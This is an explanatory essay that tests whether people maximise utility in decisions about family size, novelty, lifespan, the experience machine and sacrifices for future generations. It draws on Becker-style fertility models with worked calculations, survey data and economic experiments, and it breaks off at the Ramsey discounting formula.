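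Most of the data showed richer families having fewer children. Becker suspected this was because poorer couples knew less about contraception. In a 1941 survey of couples in Indianapolis, the lowest income group averaged 2.3 children and one of the higher groups 1.5. But among couples who had planned every birth, the richest had more than twice as many children as the poorest. This supports Becker's explanation, though poor couples who planned every birth may have been unusually keen on small families.

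Even among Americans born in 1948, who grew up with the pill, richer couples still had fewer children, according to *The economics of fertility* (Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, 2023). The pattern weakened once everyone knew about contraception but didn't disappear, which suggests that ignorance of contraception was not the whole explanation.

### Why another child costs rich parents more

*Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children* (Becker and Lewis 1974, first published in 1973) offered an explanation that did not depend on ignorance. Suppose a couple with three children spend $100,000 on each. If they get richer and decide to spend $200,000 on each, the cost of raising a fourth child in the same way rises from $100,000 to $200,000. Becker had argued in 1960 that children cost rich and poor parents the same, apart from the value of the parents' time. Becker and Lewis corrected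 this, because the relevant cost to a couple deciding on another child is the cost of raising it as they raise the others.

Having n children of quality q costs π × n × q, where π is the price of one unit of quality for one child. An extra child therefore costs πq, and an extra unit of quality for every child costs πn. Having fewer children makes it cheaper to increase the quality of each, and increasing quality makes another child more expensive. Because of this feedback, a small change, such as easier contraception, can lead to a large fall in family size.

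To explain why richer parents have fewer children, Becker and Lewis also had to assume that as people get richer, they want much more quality but hardly any more children. They found this plausible, but it does not follow from the idea that parents maximise utility. They noted that their reasoning about prices applies equally to cars and houses, and rich people do not usually own fewer cars than poor people.

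### A worked example

de la Croix and Doepke (2002), in *Inequality and Growth*, built a model in which parents choose both the number of children and their education. In a simplified version, a household's utility is

U = ln c + g ln(n h), with h = (k + e)ᵃ,

and its budget is

c + n e + f w n = w.

The symbols have these meanings:

- c is what the parents spend on themselves.
- n is the number of children.
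- e is the amount the parents spend on each child's education.
- h is each child's skill as an adult.
- k represents the skill that children acquire without paid education.
- a, between 0 and 1, is how strongly education raises skill.
- g is how much the parents care about their children's number and skill, compared with their own spending.
- w is what the household would earn if it spent all its time at work.
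- f is the fraction of that time that each child takes up, so f w n is the pay the parents give up.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as the amount gets larger.

The parents' best choice takes four steps to work out:

1. An extra child costs e + f w, and each unit of money is worth 1/c in utility. The child adds g/n. At the best choice these are equal, so n(e + f w) = g c. Putting this into the budget gives c = w/(1 + g), so the parents devote a share g/(1 + g) of w to their children, whatever their wage.
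2. An extra unit of education for every child costs n and adds g a/(k + e). These are equal when n(k + e) = a g c.
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (k + e)/(e + f w) = a. Hence e = (a f w − k)/(1 − a), and the full cost of a child is e + f w = (f w − k)/(1 − a).
4. The number of children is the total that parents devote to children, divided by the full cost of each:

n = (1 − a) g w / ((1 + g)(f w − k)).

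With f = 0.1, a = 0.5, g = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Wage w | Education per child e | Full cost per child | Total devoted to children | Children n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 1.90 |

When the wage rises from 1 to 4, parents devote four times as much to their children in total, but each child costs seven times as much. They therefore have fewer children, even though every row uses the same utility function and so their tastes have not changed. Below a wage of 1, parents pay for no education and have 3.33 children. However high the wage, they never have fewer than 1.67.

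The wage affects family size in the model because the price of education stays the same. This is reasonable for two families in one city, who pay similar fees for the same teacher. But as a country gets richer, teachers' pay rises too. Doepke and colleagues point out that if it rises exactly in line with other wages, family size in the model does not change. The model can then explain why fertility falls as countries develop only if education becomes more valuable. For example, when the price of education rises with wages, increasing a from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the number of children from 3.33 to 2.

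An increase in *a* could mean that schooling now does more for a child's skills. But parents would make the same choices if they had only come to care more about having skilled children, so we cannot tell from records of family size and school fees whether the world or the parents' utility function changed.

### Caring about the whole family line

The parents in this example value their children's skills directly. In *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (Barro and Becker, 1989), parents care about their children's utility instead. Since the children will care about their own children in the same way, the first parent's utility depends on the entire family line. A common way to write this is

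U₀ = u(c₀) + α N₁¹⁻ᵋ u(c₁) + α² N₂¹⁻ᵋ u(c₂) + …

Here Nₜ is the number of descendants in generation t, and u(cₜ) is the utility each gets from consumption. The number α measures how much parents care about the next generation, and ε measures how quickly their concern for each child falls as they have more children.

With α = 1 and ε = 0, this is the plain sum of utility over everyone in the family line, which resembles life experience for a single family. With ε = 0.5, having four children instead of one, all equally well off, only doubles the value of that generation to the parent. So a parent who cares about every descendant might still stop at two children and leave each of them more money.

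Few people can be working out how much their great-great-grandchildren will consume, so the model is more believable as a description of what parents choose than of how they think. But the original version did not closely match how fertility responded to falling mortality and rising productivity.

### Do richer people still have fewer children?

The poorest countries still have far higher fertility than the richest, but among rich countries the relationship has reversed. Doepke and colleagues found that in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the richer members had lower fertility in the 1970s and early 1980s but have tended to have higher fertility since 1987. Within many rich countries, income now makes little difference to family size.

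The relationship between women's work and births shows a similar reversal. If mothers do most of the childcare, the main cost of an extra child is the mother's lost pay. In a version of the model without education, the number of children is proportional to 1 + (husband's wage / wife's wage). Women's pay in the United States rose from roughly 50 to 80 per cent of men's between the late nineteenth century and today. In the model, this rise lowers that sum from 3 to 2.25, so couples have a quarter fewer children. For a long time the data fitted this pattern, and countries where more women had jobs had fewer births. But across OECD countries, the correlation between women's employment and births went from about −0.5 in 1980 to 0.75 a decade later.

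Doepke and colleagues argue that the old trade-offs still exist but no longer explain most of the differences between rich countries. When a nursery or the father looks after a child, the cost of having that child depends less on the mother's wage. Where childcare, flexible jobs and helpful fathers are common, women can have both careers and several children. This explanation is consistent with couples maximising utility, but economists added it after the old pattern had broken down. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) likewise conclude that explanations like Becker's fit the long fall in fertility during development but not the recent differences among rich countries.

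Even before the reversal, Becker and Lewis had noted that, under the theory, family size might fall with income among poorer families and rise among richer ones. Because the theory is compatible with falling, flat and rising relationships between income and family size, finding any one of them gives it little support.

The model predicts that money from sources other than higher wages will lead to more children, because it makes parents richer without making their time more expensive. This prediction has held up better. Doepke and colleagues report that fertility usually does go up when men's incomes rise for reasons unrelated to the family's other circumstances. Rising house prices also increase births among people who already own a home, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New paper explores complex factors behind declining fertility*. These findings are good evidence that people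 consider what they can afford when deciding whether to have children. They do not show that people decide as consistently as a utility maximiser would, since someone following a rough rule such as "have another when money is less tight" would respond in the same direction.

### Paying people to have children

Cash payments offer a more direct test. A payment of b for each child replaces f w with f w − b in the formula for n. At a wage of 4, a payment worth a tenth of a child's full cost would raise the number of children from 1.90 to 2.38. That is a large response to a large payment, which comes to more than eight months' pay per child if w stands for 40 years of earnings. A bonus of two months' pay would raise the number by only 5 per cent, to 2.00.

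Singapore's fertility rate fell steeply, to 0.87, despite its payments to parents. The payments were too small to offset whatever else was reducing births, but they may still have had an effect. If they raised births by 5 per cent, the rate would have been about 0.83 without them. The fall therefore does not show that parents ignore money. Measuring the effect of the payments would require comparing similar couples who could and could not claim them.

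UNFPA (2025), the United Nations agency for reproductive health, calls baby bonuses largely ineffective. It also objects to pressure on people's reproductive choices, so it has reason to dislike fertility targets even where they work. Kearney and Levine (2026) reviewed the usual policies for rich countries and concluded that governments may need to go beyond them to have much effect.

A weak response to a large payment would count against the numbers in the worked example, particularly the assumption that couples can have 1.9 or 2.38 children. A real couple deciding between one child and two may be so far from wanting the second that even a year's pay would not persuade them, and their preferences can still be coherent. A couple who turned down a second child with the bonus but would have had one without it, in otherwise identical circumstances, would be harder to reconcile with a fixed utility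 function.

### Have people's priorities changed?

Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, compared women by birth year and found that childlessness had risen at every observed age and that completed families had become smaller. They argue that short-term changes in incomes or prices cannot explain a decline this widespread. They attribute it to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life. To represent this, they add social norms and each generation's circumstances to Becker's model.

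Kearney and Levine's phrase covers changes in both what people want and what they can do, since they include new ways to spend money and leisure. A woman who would always have preferred an interesting career to a third child might still have had the third child in 1955, when few employers would have offered her that career. Her granddaughter could have the same utility function and choose the career.

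In the worked example, these possibilities have different observable effects. The number of children at a wage of 4 would fall from 1.90 to a little under 0.9 if we either cut g from 0.5 to 0.18, so that parents care much less about children, or doubled f from 0.1 to 0.2, so that each child takes twice as much time.

| | Original values | Parents care less (g = 0.18) | Children take more time (f = 0.2) |
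|---|---|---|---|
| Children n | 1.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Education per child e | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Share of w devoted to children | 33% | 15% | 33% |

If people have lost interest in children, they should spend a smaller share of their time and money on children, and no more than before on each child's education. If children have become more demanding, that share should not fall, and education spending per child should rise. The model therefore still makes predictions when tastes change, as long as the theorist says which taste changed and checks something besides the birth rate. Lowering g whenever births fall, without checking anything else, only restates that births fell.

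Parents in many rich countries spend more time with each child than parents did in the 1960s, which fits the last column better. Children need about as much feeding and washing as they ever did, but parents may be doing more because other parents do. Becker argued in 1960 that this kind of social pressure changes people's tastes and not the cost of children, though a mother who feels she has to attend every football match might consider it a cost. Economists can model the same pressure as either a taste or a constraint, so the distinction is partly a modelling choice.

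Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, emphasises a conflict between men and women. Women have gained more independence, and they benefit more than men from giving up traditional roles. If a woman doubts that a future husband will share the work at home, she may decide against children or put them off, often for too long. Each person may be choosing sensibly, given what the other is likely to do, but a man and a woman who both wanted two children could end up with none because he could not convince her beforehand that he would do his part. Doepke and colleagues report that many couples disagree about having another child, and that disagreement is more common and fertility is lower in countries where fathers do little childcare. The worked example leaves out these conflicts because it gives the household a single utility function.

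### The children people say they wanted

If parents chose exactly the family size they wanted, one might expect few of them to report having more or fewer children than they wanted. UNFPA and the polling company YouGov surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries that hold 37 per cent of the world's population. People most often wanted two children. People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025* (2025), a summary of the findings, reports that about 18 per cent of adults of reproductive age expected to miss the number they wanted, with 11 per cent expecting too few children and 7 per cent too many.

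These errors largely cancel out. If everyone who expected to have more or fewer children than they wanted was off by one, giving them all the number they wanted would raise the average by only 0.04 children. If those who expected too few were each short by two, the average would rise by 0.15. UNFPA's director, Natalia Kanem, said the problem was a lack of choice, not of desire. That may be true for people who have fewer children than they want, but a lack of choice cannot explain much of the fall from five children per woman to a little over two. Even if every woman had two children, the most common wish, the population would slowly shrink.

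But younger adults may be too hopeful. The bne IntelliNews article *UNFPA survey reveals why millions can't have the families they dream of* reports that 43 per cent of respondents over 50 said their families had not turned out as they had wanted. That figure also includes people who had more children than they wanted. Older respondents had less access to contraception when they were young and were recalling wishes from decades earlier, so today's young adults will not necessarily miss their goals as often.

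Constraints explain part of the gap. In the survey, 39 per cent of respondents cited financial limitations as a reason for having fewer children than they would like, according to UN News (2025). UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026) describes a later survey of 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Money and housing were an important barrier to having children for 72 per cent of them, though these were internet users who do not represent their countries. Most people in 1950 were much poorer and had more children. "We can't afford it" therefore often seems to mean that a couple cannot afford another child at the standard they now consider necessary, which is the situation Becker and Lewis described.

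A maximiser can want more than she has. Someone who would like a larger flat but stays in a small one because of the rent has not made a mistake. Becker made a related point that surveys of ideal family size are hard to interpret without knowing what income the respondent had in mind. A woman who says she wants three children may be imagining a life with cheap housing and a helpful husband. If she then has one child in a rented room, both her answer and her choice can fit the same utility function.

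Haridass (2026), in *What 109,000 young adults tell us about family formation*, goes further and says that young people are responding rationally to constraints. The survey cannot establish that, because respondents reported what stood in their way, and people can name an obstacle just as readily whether they plan well or badly.

Poor planning surely accounts for some of the gap. About 32 per cent of respondents in the 2025 survey said that they or a partner had had an unintended pregnancy. Twenty-three per cent had wanted a child at some time but been unable to have one then, and more than 40 per cent of this group eventually gave up. Some of them were ill or had no partner, which better planning might not have fixed. Others may have waited because they overestimated how long they would remain fertile.

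People can also be wrong about what children require. Bryan Caplan, an economist, argues in *My Moment with Gary Becker* that the trade-off between the number of children and their quality is often illusory, because research on genetics suggests that parents' efforts make less difference than they think. In the worked example, parents with a wage of 4 who believe that a is 0.5 have 1.90 children. If they knew that a was really 0.2, they would have 3.05. These parents are maximising expected utility based on a false belief, and better information would lead them to have more children. Other mistakes have the opposite effect. Doepke and colleagues cite evidence from Ilyana Kuziemko and co-authors that recent generations of women in Britain and the United States underestimated how much motherhood would reduce their employment. Some of them might have had fewer children if they had known.

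Regret in later life does not prove that someone chose badly. Becker pointed out that parents cannot know in advance what sort of child they will have, so they have to act on expected utility, and the result may be better or worse than they expected. People who decide against children face the same uncertainty. A woman who chose a promising career over having a family might regret it after losing her job at 50, even though the career offered higher expected utility when she was 30. Her regret would be a sign of error if she had ignored something she could have known at the time.

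Preferences can also change, which makes a fixed utility function harder to defend. Someone who wanted four children at 22 may want no more after a year of looking after the first. Her beliefs may have changed because she learned how tiring it is, or she may have come to care more about other things. Parents who did not want a third child often cannot imagine life without it once it is born. A couple who plan every year to start a family the next year, but keep putting it off, may have present bias, like people who postpone tedious work.

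The UNFPA survey questioned each person once, so it cannot separate these cases. Researchers would need to ask the same people repeatedly how many children they want under specified conditions, such as a given income and a partner who shares the childcare, and then see what they do when those conditions arise. Suppose a woman says at 25 that she would have a second child under certain conditions. If those conditions hold when she is 35, and she gives the same answer but does not try for a second child, lack of money would be a poor explanation.

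## Do people seek as much life and as many new experiences as they can?

People who choose small families might still be trying to get as much as possible out of their own lives. They could do this by living longer or by having better years. New experiences are only one thing that might make a year better.

### A happy life or an eventful one

The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Angola whether their ideal life would be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. *A psychologically rich life* (2021) describes psychological richness as a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective.

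Scientific American gives the shares of people who chose the happy and meaningful lives, and Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life* gives the share who chose the rich one. The adjectives in the table are from Oishi's work, as used in a Swedish study, *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*.

| Ideal life | Adjectives | Share choosing it, from lowest to highest country |
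|---|---|---|
| Happy | pleasant, stable, simple, comfortable | 49.7% to 69.9% |
| Meaningful | purposeful, fulfilling, virtuous, dedicated | 14.2% to 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | eventful, interesting, dramatic, surprising | 6.7% to 16.8% |

Even where the rich life was most popular, five in six people preferred another kind of life. But someone might want an interesting life without a dramatic one, and people who had to pick one life could not ask for a mixture. Oishi and colleagues also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans about their greatest regret. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer. So more people feel they have missed out on variety than would choose the rich life over the others.

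Richness also differs from pleasure. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* finds that people with psychologically rich lives tend to report thrill and compassion, but also grief. Someone who turns down such a life may still be seeking the best experiences she can have, if she judges experiences by how pleasant they are.

### Why people go back to the same places

Phone records show how often people go somewhere new. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2016) covers the movements of about 40,000 people over 10 months to two years. A place counted as familiar if someone had visited it at least twice in the previous 20 weeks and averaged more than ten minutes a week there. People typically had about 25 familiar places at any time.

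The places on this list changed, although its length did not. People kept discovering new places, and between 7 and 20 per cent of these became familiar, depending on the dataset, while people stopped going to about as many old ones. The total number of places a person had visited grew roughly as t^0.7, where t is the time since recording began, so people had visited about 1.6 times as many places after two years as after one. Part of this slowdown is due to the method, because even a person's own home counts as new on the first day.

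A stricter definition gives a much shorter list. *On Location Relevance and Diversity in Human Mobility Data* (2020) cites an estimate that people visit only 2.14 places frequently, which for many is presumably little more than home and work.

People repeat other choices too. In 2014 Ashton Anderson and colleagues examined data ranging from visits to businesses to rewatched videos, and found that the best predictor of whether someone would choose a thing again was how recently they had last chosen it. Time-use surveys are weaker evidence. In recent rounds of the American Time Use Survey, people watched television for more than two and a half hours a day, about half their leisure time. This doesn't look like a determined search for new experience, but the survey doesn't record whether they had seen what they watched before.

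Repetition can also be more enjoyable than people expect. In experiments that Ed O'Brien published in 2019, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Those who repeated the activity enjoyed it more than the others had predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. People can also seek too much variety. Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman found in 1999 that people choosing a series of songs would switch to ones they liked less just to get some variety.

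### Ten meals left

Something new may turn out worse than a familiar choice, and the value of trying it depends on how much time is left to benefit from what one learns. Suppose someone has ten meals left in a city. Each restaurant is worth between 0 and 10 points to her, with every value equally likely, and she learns a restaurant's value after one meal there. Her first restaurant scores 7.

A new restaurant will score 5 on average, so if she tries one, she gives up 2 points on average that evening. But it has a 30 per cent chance of scoring above 7, and if it does, it will beat 7 by 1.5 points on average and she can go back there for every later meal. The expected gain is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 points per later meal, so she needs at least five later meals to make up for the 2 points.

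| Meals left, including tonight's | Expected points if she always returns to the 7 | Expected points if she tries one new place, then returns to the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63 | 64.6 |
| 6 | 42 | 42.25 |
| 5 | 35 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |

If nothing beats the first restaurant, she should eat in five different places and then go back to the first for her last five meals. More generally, if her best score so far is x (at least 5) and she has m later meals, she should try somewhere new when

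m × (10 − x)² / 20 > x − 5.

If her first meal had scored 9, she would need more than 80 later meals to justify trying anywhere else.

Someone who wanted the most enjoyable meals, rather than as many different experiences as possible, might eat in only five restaurants instead of ten. Her repeat visits are therefore no evidence that she has failed to maximise the value of her experience. In this example, a favourite meal never becomes boring and restaurants never change. If restaurants do change, she has a reason to keep exploring occasionally, much as the people in the phone records did.

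The time people expect to have left also affects whose company they choose. The psychologist Laura Carstensen has found that older people tend to prefer close friends and family to new acquaintances, and that younger people do the same when they imagine having little time left.

### How long do people want to live?

Most people want to live somewhat longer than they can expect to, but not dramatically so. Pew Research Center asked 8,750 American adults to what age they would choose to live (*On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91*, 2025). Their average answer was 13 years above American life expectancy at birth. Sixteen per cent chose an age below 80, and only 7 per cent chose 120 or more (Pew Research Center, 2025). The median was 90, the same as in Pew's 2013 survey on ideal lifespans.

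When Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to choose the right age to die, considering both the quality and the length of life, 44.6 per cent picked 90 or older (*More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die*, 2026). Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, surveyed 5,000 people in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan. People generally wanted to live beyond their country's life expectancy, except in Japan, where life expectancy is already long and people wanted slightly less than that.

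Most people value health more than extra years. McKeever's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (2026) describes a survey in which 64 per cent of Americans said they would accept a shorter life if it were free from physical and mental decline. The Korea Daily's *Healthy Lifespan* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of adults in another survey preferred a shorter healthy life to a long one in poor health.

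A maximiser of life experience could also prefer a shorter, healthy life to a longer one that ends in severe illness. Suppose a healthy year is worth 1 and a year of severe illness is worth 0.2. Eighty healthy years are then worth 80, while 90 years that end with 15 years of severe illness are worth 75 + 3 = 78.

A better test removes the decline that comes with age. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how long they would choose to live if they aged normally, and how long if a pill kept them young. The median rose from 90 years to only 120, and just 29.3 per cent wanted to live forever. In a second study in 27 countries, the median with the pill ranged from 100 years in several Asian countries to 500 in Peru and Spain.

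If every extra year would be worth having, someone who maximised life experience would never name a limit. Most people did, even though they could have written "forever". Some may have expected to outlive everyone they loved and thought the later years would not be worth having, and others may not have taken the pill seriously. People may also change their minds as the limit approaches. A healthy woman who once chose 120 might well ask for more at 119. Buder and Biró found that older people gave higher target ages everywhere except Japan, which fits this idea, but may also be because people are unlikely to choose an age they have already passed.

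Many people say they would not give up a favourite pleasure to live longer. McKeever reports that if a safe treatment could add ten healthy years, a third of respondents would give up alcohol for it, but only 15 per cent would give up their favourite food, and nearly a fifth would give up nothing. Someone with 40 years left who refuses ten more to keep eating her favourite food is maximising life experience only if the food makes every year 25 per cent better, which few foods could do. The offer was imaginary, but Buder and Biró likewise found that large majorities in all five countries put enjoying life ahead of living long.

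Smoking involves a real trade-off of this kind. Richard Doll and colleagues reported in 2004 that British male doctors who kept smoking died about ten years younger than those who had never smoked. If smoking shortens a life from 80 years to 70, each of those 70 years would have to be 14 per cent better to make up for the loss. More than a billion people use tobacco, but about two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit. Their smoking counts against the claim that people maximise life experience, but it is poor evidence that they would calmly choose a shorter life. Many may keep putting off quitting, like the people who plan to do tedious work tomorrow and then delay it again.

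### The experience machine

So far, the value of a life has depended only on what it is like to live it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment to show that people care about more than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experience you want for the rest of your life. You could seem to write a great poem or love someone who loved you back, and you would not remember having plugged in. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need you to stay behind.

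If people cared only about experience, they would accept the experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred reality to the machine. Many philosophers took this common reaction as proof that being in touch with reality is good for people in itself, apart from any pleasure it brings.

Some refusals are hard to interpret. About a third of the students who refused did not accept the scenario as described. People who worry that the machine might break down, for instance, are responding to a risk the scenario excludes. Others may have shown status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

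Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine, then asked whether they wanted to leave. When life outside meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. Accounts often quote this 13 per cent without mentioning the prison, though avoiding prison is a good reason to stay in the machine whatever one thinks of reality. In the other, more informative versions, about half chose reality, whether the scenario left life outside undescribed or made them a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Someone who cared only about pleasure, or only about reality, should have chosen Monaco.

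Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. Making the scenario clearer lowered the share who preferred reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger's choice instead of the participant's own lowered it by another 12. It fell 12 more points when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine, so that neither option was the status quo. In that last version, 55 per cent favoured the machine. Only the last change isolated status quo bias directly, so the bias probably explains less of the original reaction than the total 40-point fall suggests.

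Wanting to keep one's present life may not be a bias. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people may reasonably want to hold on to particular things they value, such as their relationships. Weijers tested this idea in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) with American adults recruited online. When the machine offered a more enjoyable life with simulated versions of their favourite people, 42 per cent thought it best for them to accept. The share rose to 68 per cent in another version, in which all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way.

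The machine offered the same experiences in both versions, so the difference came from what remained in reality. Many people evidently wanted to stay in reality because their friends and family were there. The other 32 per cent still refused the machine, perhaps because they valued reality itself, familiar places or the chance to make new friends. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) suggests that most people would prefer simulated versions of those they love to familiar real places with nobody in them, but this rests on a thought experiment, not a survey.

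De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) again argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to enter the experience machine. If he is right, the refusals are poor evidence that contact with reality makes a life better, but they still count against the claim that people maximise experience. Someone who turns down a more enjoyable life because she dislikes change has not chosen the best experiences available. Even in the version Weijers designed to remove bias, 45 per cent favoured reality over a more enjoyable life in the machine.

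### Truth, attachment and achievement

Some philosophers avoid the status quo problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in a machine. When Rowland tested such a case in 2017, more than 90 per cent of participants said a stranger should choose the real life. However, participants did not have the option of saying that the lives were equally good. The stranger would also lose nothing by choosing the real life, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality matters would favour it.

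Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world, and the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Part of the rise may be because a pill is more familiar than a machine, but many people seem to object less to artificial pleasure than to a false picture of their own lives.

Fewer than one in ten participants in the first study by Hornsey and colleagues wanted a life of happiness without sadness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* uses other international data and concludes that the wish to be as happy as possible is found mainly in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

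People also want their lives to have meaning. *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich, 2026) surveyed 2,608 working-age adults in the Netherlands, and almost half rated a meaningful life at least as important as a happy one. Respondents often said that work, helping others and contributing to society gave life meaning. When they judged descriptions of fictional people, they thought having children made a life more meaningful but no happier. Yet respondents who rated meaning at least as highly as happiness were less likely to have children, probably because fewer of them had partners.

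These answers do not prove that people value achievement apart from the experience of it, since a machine could also provide the feeling of having helped someone. Plugging in takes away real achievements, real companions and true beliefs all at once, and only companionship has been tested largely on its own. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people value attachment for more than the experience it brings, but the evidence is weaker for truth and weaker still for achievement. Someone who prefers real friends to indistinguishable simulated ones can still be maximising utility, but her utility function must assign different values to two lives that feel identical.

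## How much do people give up for future generations?

Most of the people a maximiser of life experience would care about are strangers who have not been born yet. She would value a good year of life in 2226 as much as a good year now, so she would make any sacrifice that gave later people more than she lost. Evidence from experiments, property prices and climate policy suggests that most people will make some sacrifices for future generations, though usually small ones.

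### A pool that refills

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports a game in which five strangers shared a pool of 100 units and each could take up to 20. If the five took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five groups on average. The players were Americans working online, who could earn up to $1 on top of a 50-cent fee.

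Later groups could not repay earlier ones, so a purely selfish player would take all 20 units. But if every group took 50, their expected total would be 50 / (1 − 0.8) = 250 units, compared with 100 if the first group emptied the pool.

Sixty-eight per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still ran out. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only four had a full pool to hand over. Two pools were still full for the third group, and none for the fourth.

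One player who took too much was often enough to empty a pool. Suppose 68 per cent of people take exactly 10 units and the rest take 20. The pool survives only if all five members of a group take 10, and the chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent.

In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median vote, the middle one of the five. All 20 pools then lasted until their games ended. Three moderate voters out of five are enough to protect the pool under this rule, which would raise its chance of surviving each group from 15 to 81 per cent even if nobody changed their mind. People also became more generous under voting, and 88 per cent chose 10 units or fewer, which brings the chance to about 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people are willing to hold back only if others do too, and that a binding vote assures them that others will.

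Far more pools survived when the vote bound all five players than when it bound three and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three.

The experiment is good evidence that most people care somewhat about strangers who come after them, because a selfish majority would have voted to take 20 and voting would not have saved the pools. But taking only a fair share cost each player just 50 cents or so. When Hauser and colleagues made restraint more expensive by lowering the limit from 50 units to 40 or 30, voting still worked fairly well, though each cut of 10 units reduced a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points.

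The failure without voting appears robust. FORRT's replication record, *Cooperating with the future*, lists one replication of the study, from 2018, as successful. Lohse and Waichman's *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (2020) raised the stakes in a laboratory version. Each of three players received €10, and the game continued only if they gave up at least €15 between them. Of 17 games, five reached the second group, two the third and none the fourth.

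In other games, players could pay to reduce the earnings of members of their own group. Of 18 such games, ten reached the second group, five the third and three the fourth. This punishment helped, but much less than binding votes had. It is of interest because no authority can make every country obey a vote about the climate.

### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Japanese researchers have tried giving later generations a representative, an approach they call future design. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) put students into groups of three, which played one after another in chains. Each group had ten minutes to choose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. Choosing the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for every later group. If five successive groups all took the larger sum, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0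 yen, a total of 9,000. If they all took the smaller sum, they would receive 2,700 yen each, a total of 13,500.

Only 28 per cent of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, which paid them less. The share was 60 per cent among groups in which the researchers had asked one member to argue on behalf of later groups. This representative had no financial reason to argue well, since her pay depended on her own group's choice, like everyone else's. The other two members also spoke more favourably about the sustainable option than members of ordinary groups did.

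The percentages come from 25 ordinary groups and 35 with a representative. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the choices were not independent. Some students may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Still, the difference is large and suggests that many people neglect later generations partly because nobody mentions them.

Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked half the respondents to a Taiwanese survey to imagine themselves as future people. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent. They also describe failures in earlier work. In Bangladesh, people representing future generations changed decisions in villages but had little effect in cities, and imagining future people did not make participants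 more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

People also care more about some future strangers than others. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, sorted 1,393 people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each then decided whether to give up a quarter of a possible payment to benefit a later participant. When participants knew nothing about that person, 49 per cent made the sacrifice. The share rose to 58 per cent when the later participant would be from their own group, and fell to 41 per cent when that person would be from the other group. A second study found the same pattern among Japanese participants deciding for future Japanese or Chinese people, though no money was at stake.

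Someone maximising life experience would ignore which painter a future person liked. But she might also decline to make the sacrifice, because the later participant gained only as much as she gave up. So the half who declined did not necessarily pass up a higher total, whereas the players who emptied Hauser's pools did.

### What is a dollar worth in 200 years?

Governments have to decide explicitly how much future benefits count when they plan a railway or a limit on pollution. Many start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

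r = d + m g.

- r is the discount rate for money.
- d is the rate of pure time preference, the amount by which wellbeing counts for less with each year of delay, just because it comes later.
- m is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people when their consumption rises by 1 per cent.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

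If people will be 2 per cent richer next year and m is 1, an extra dollar will do them about 2 per cent less good than it would now. So r is about 2 per cent even if d is zero.

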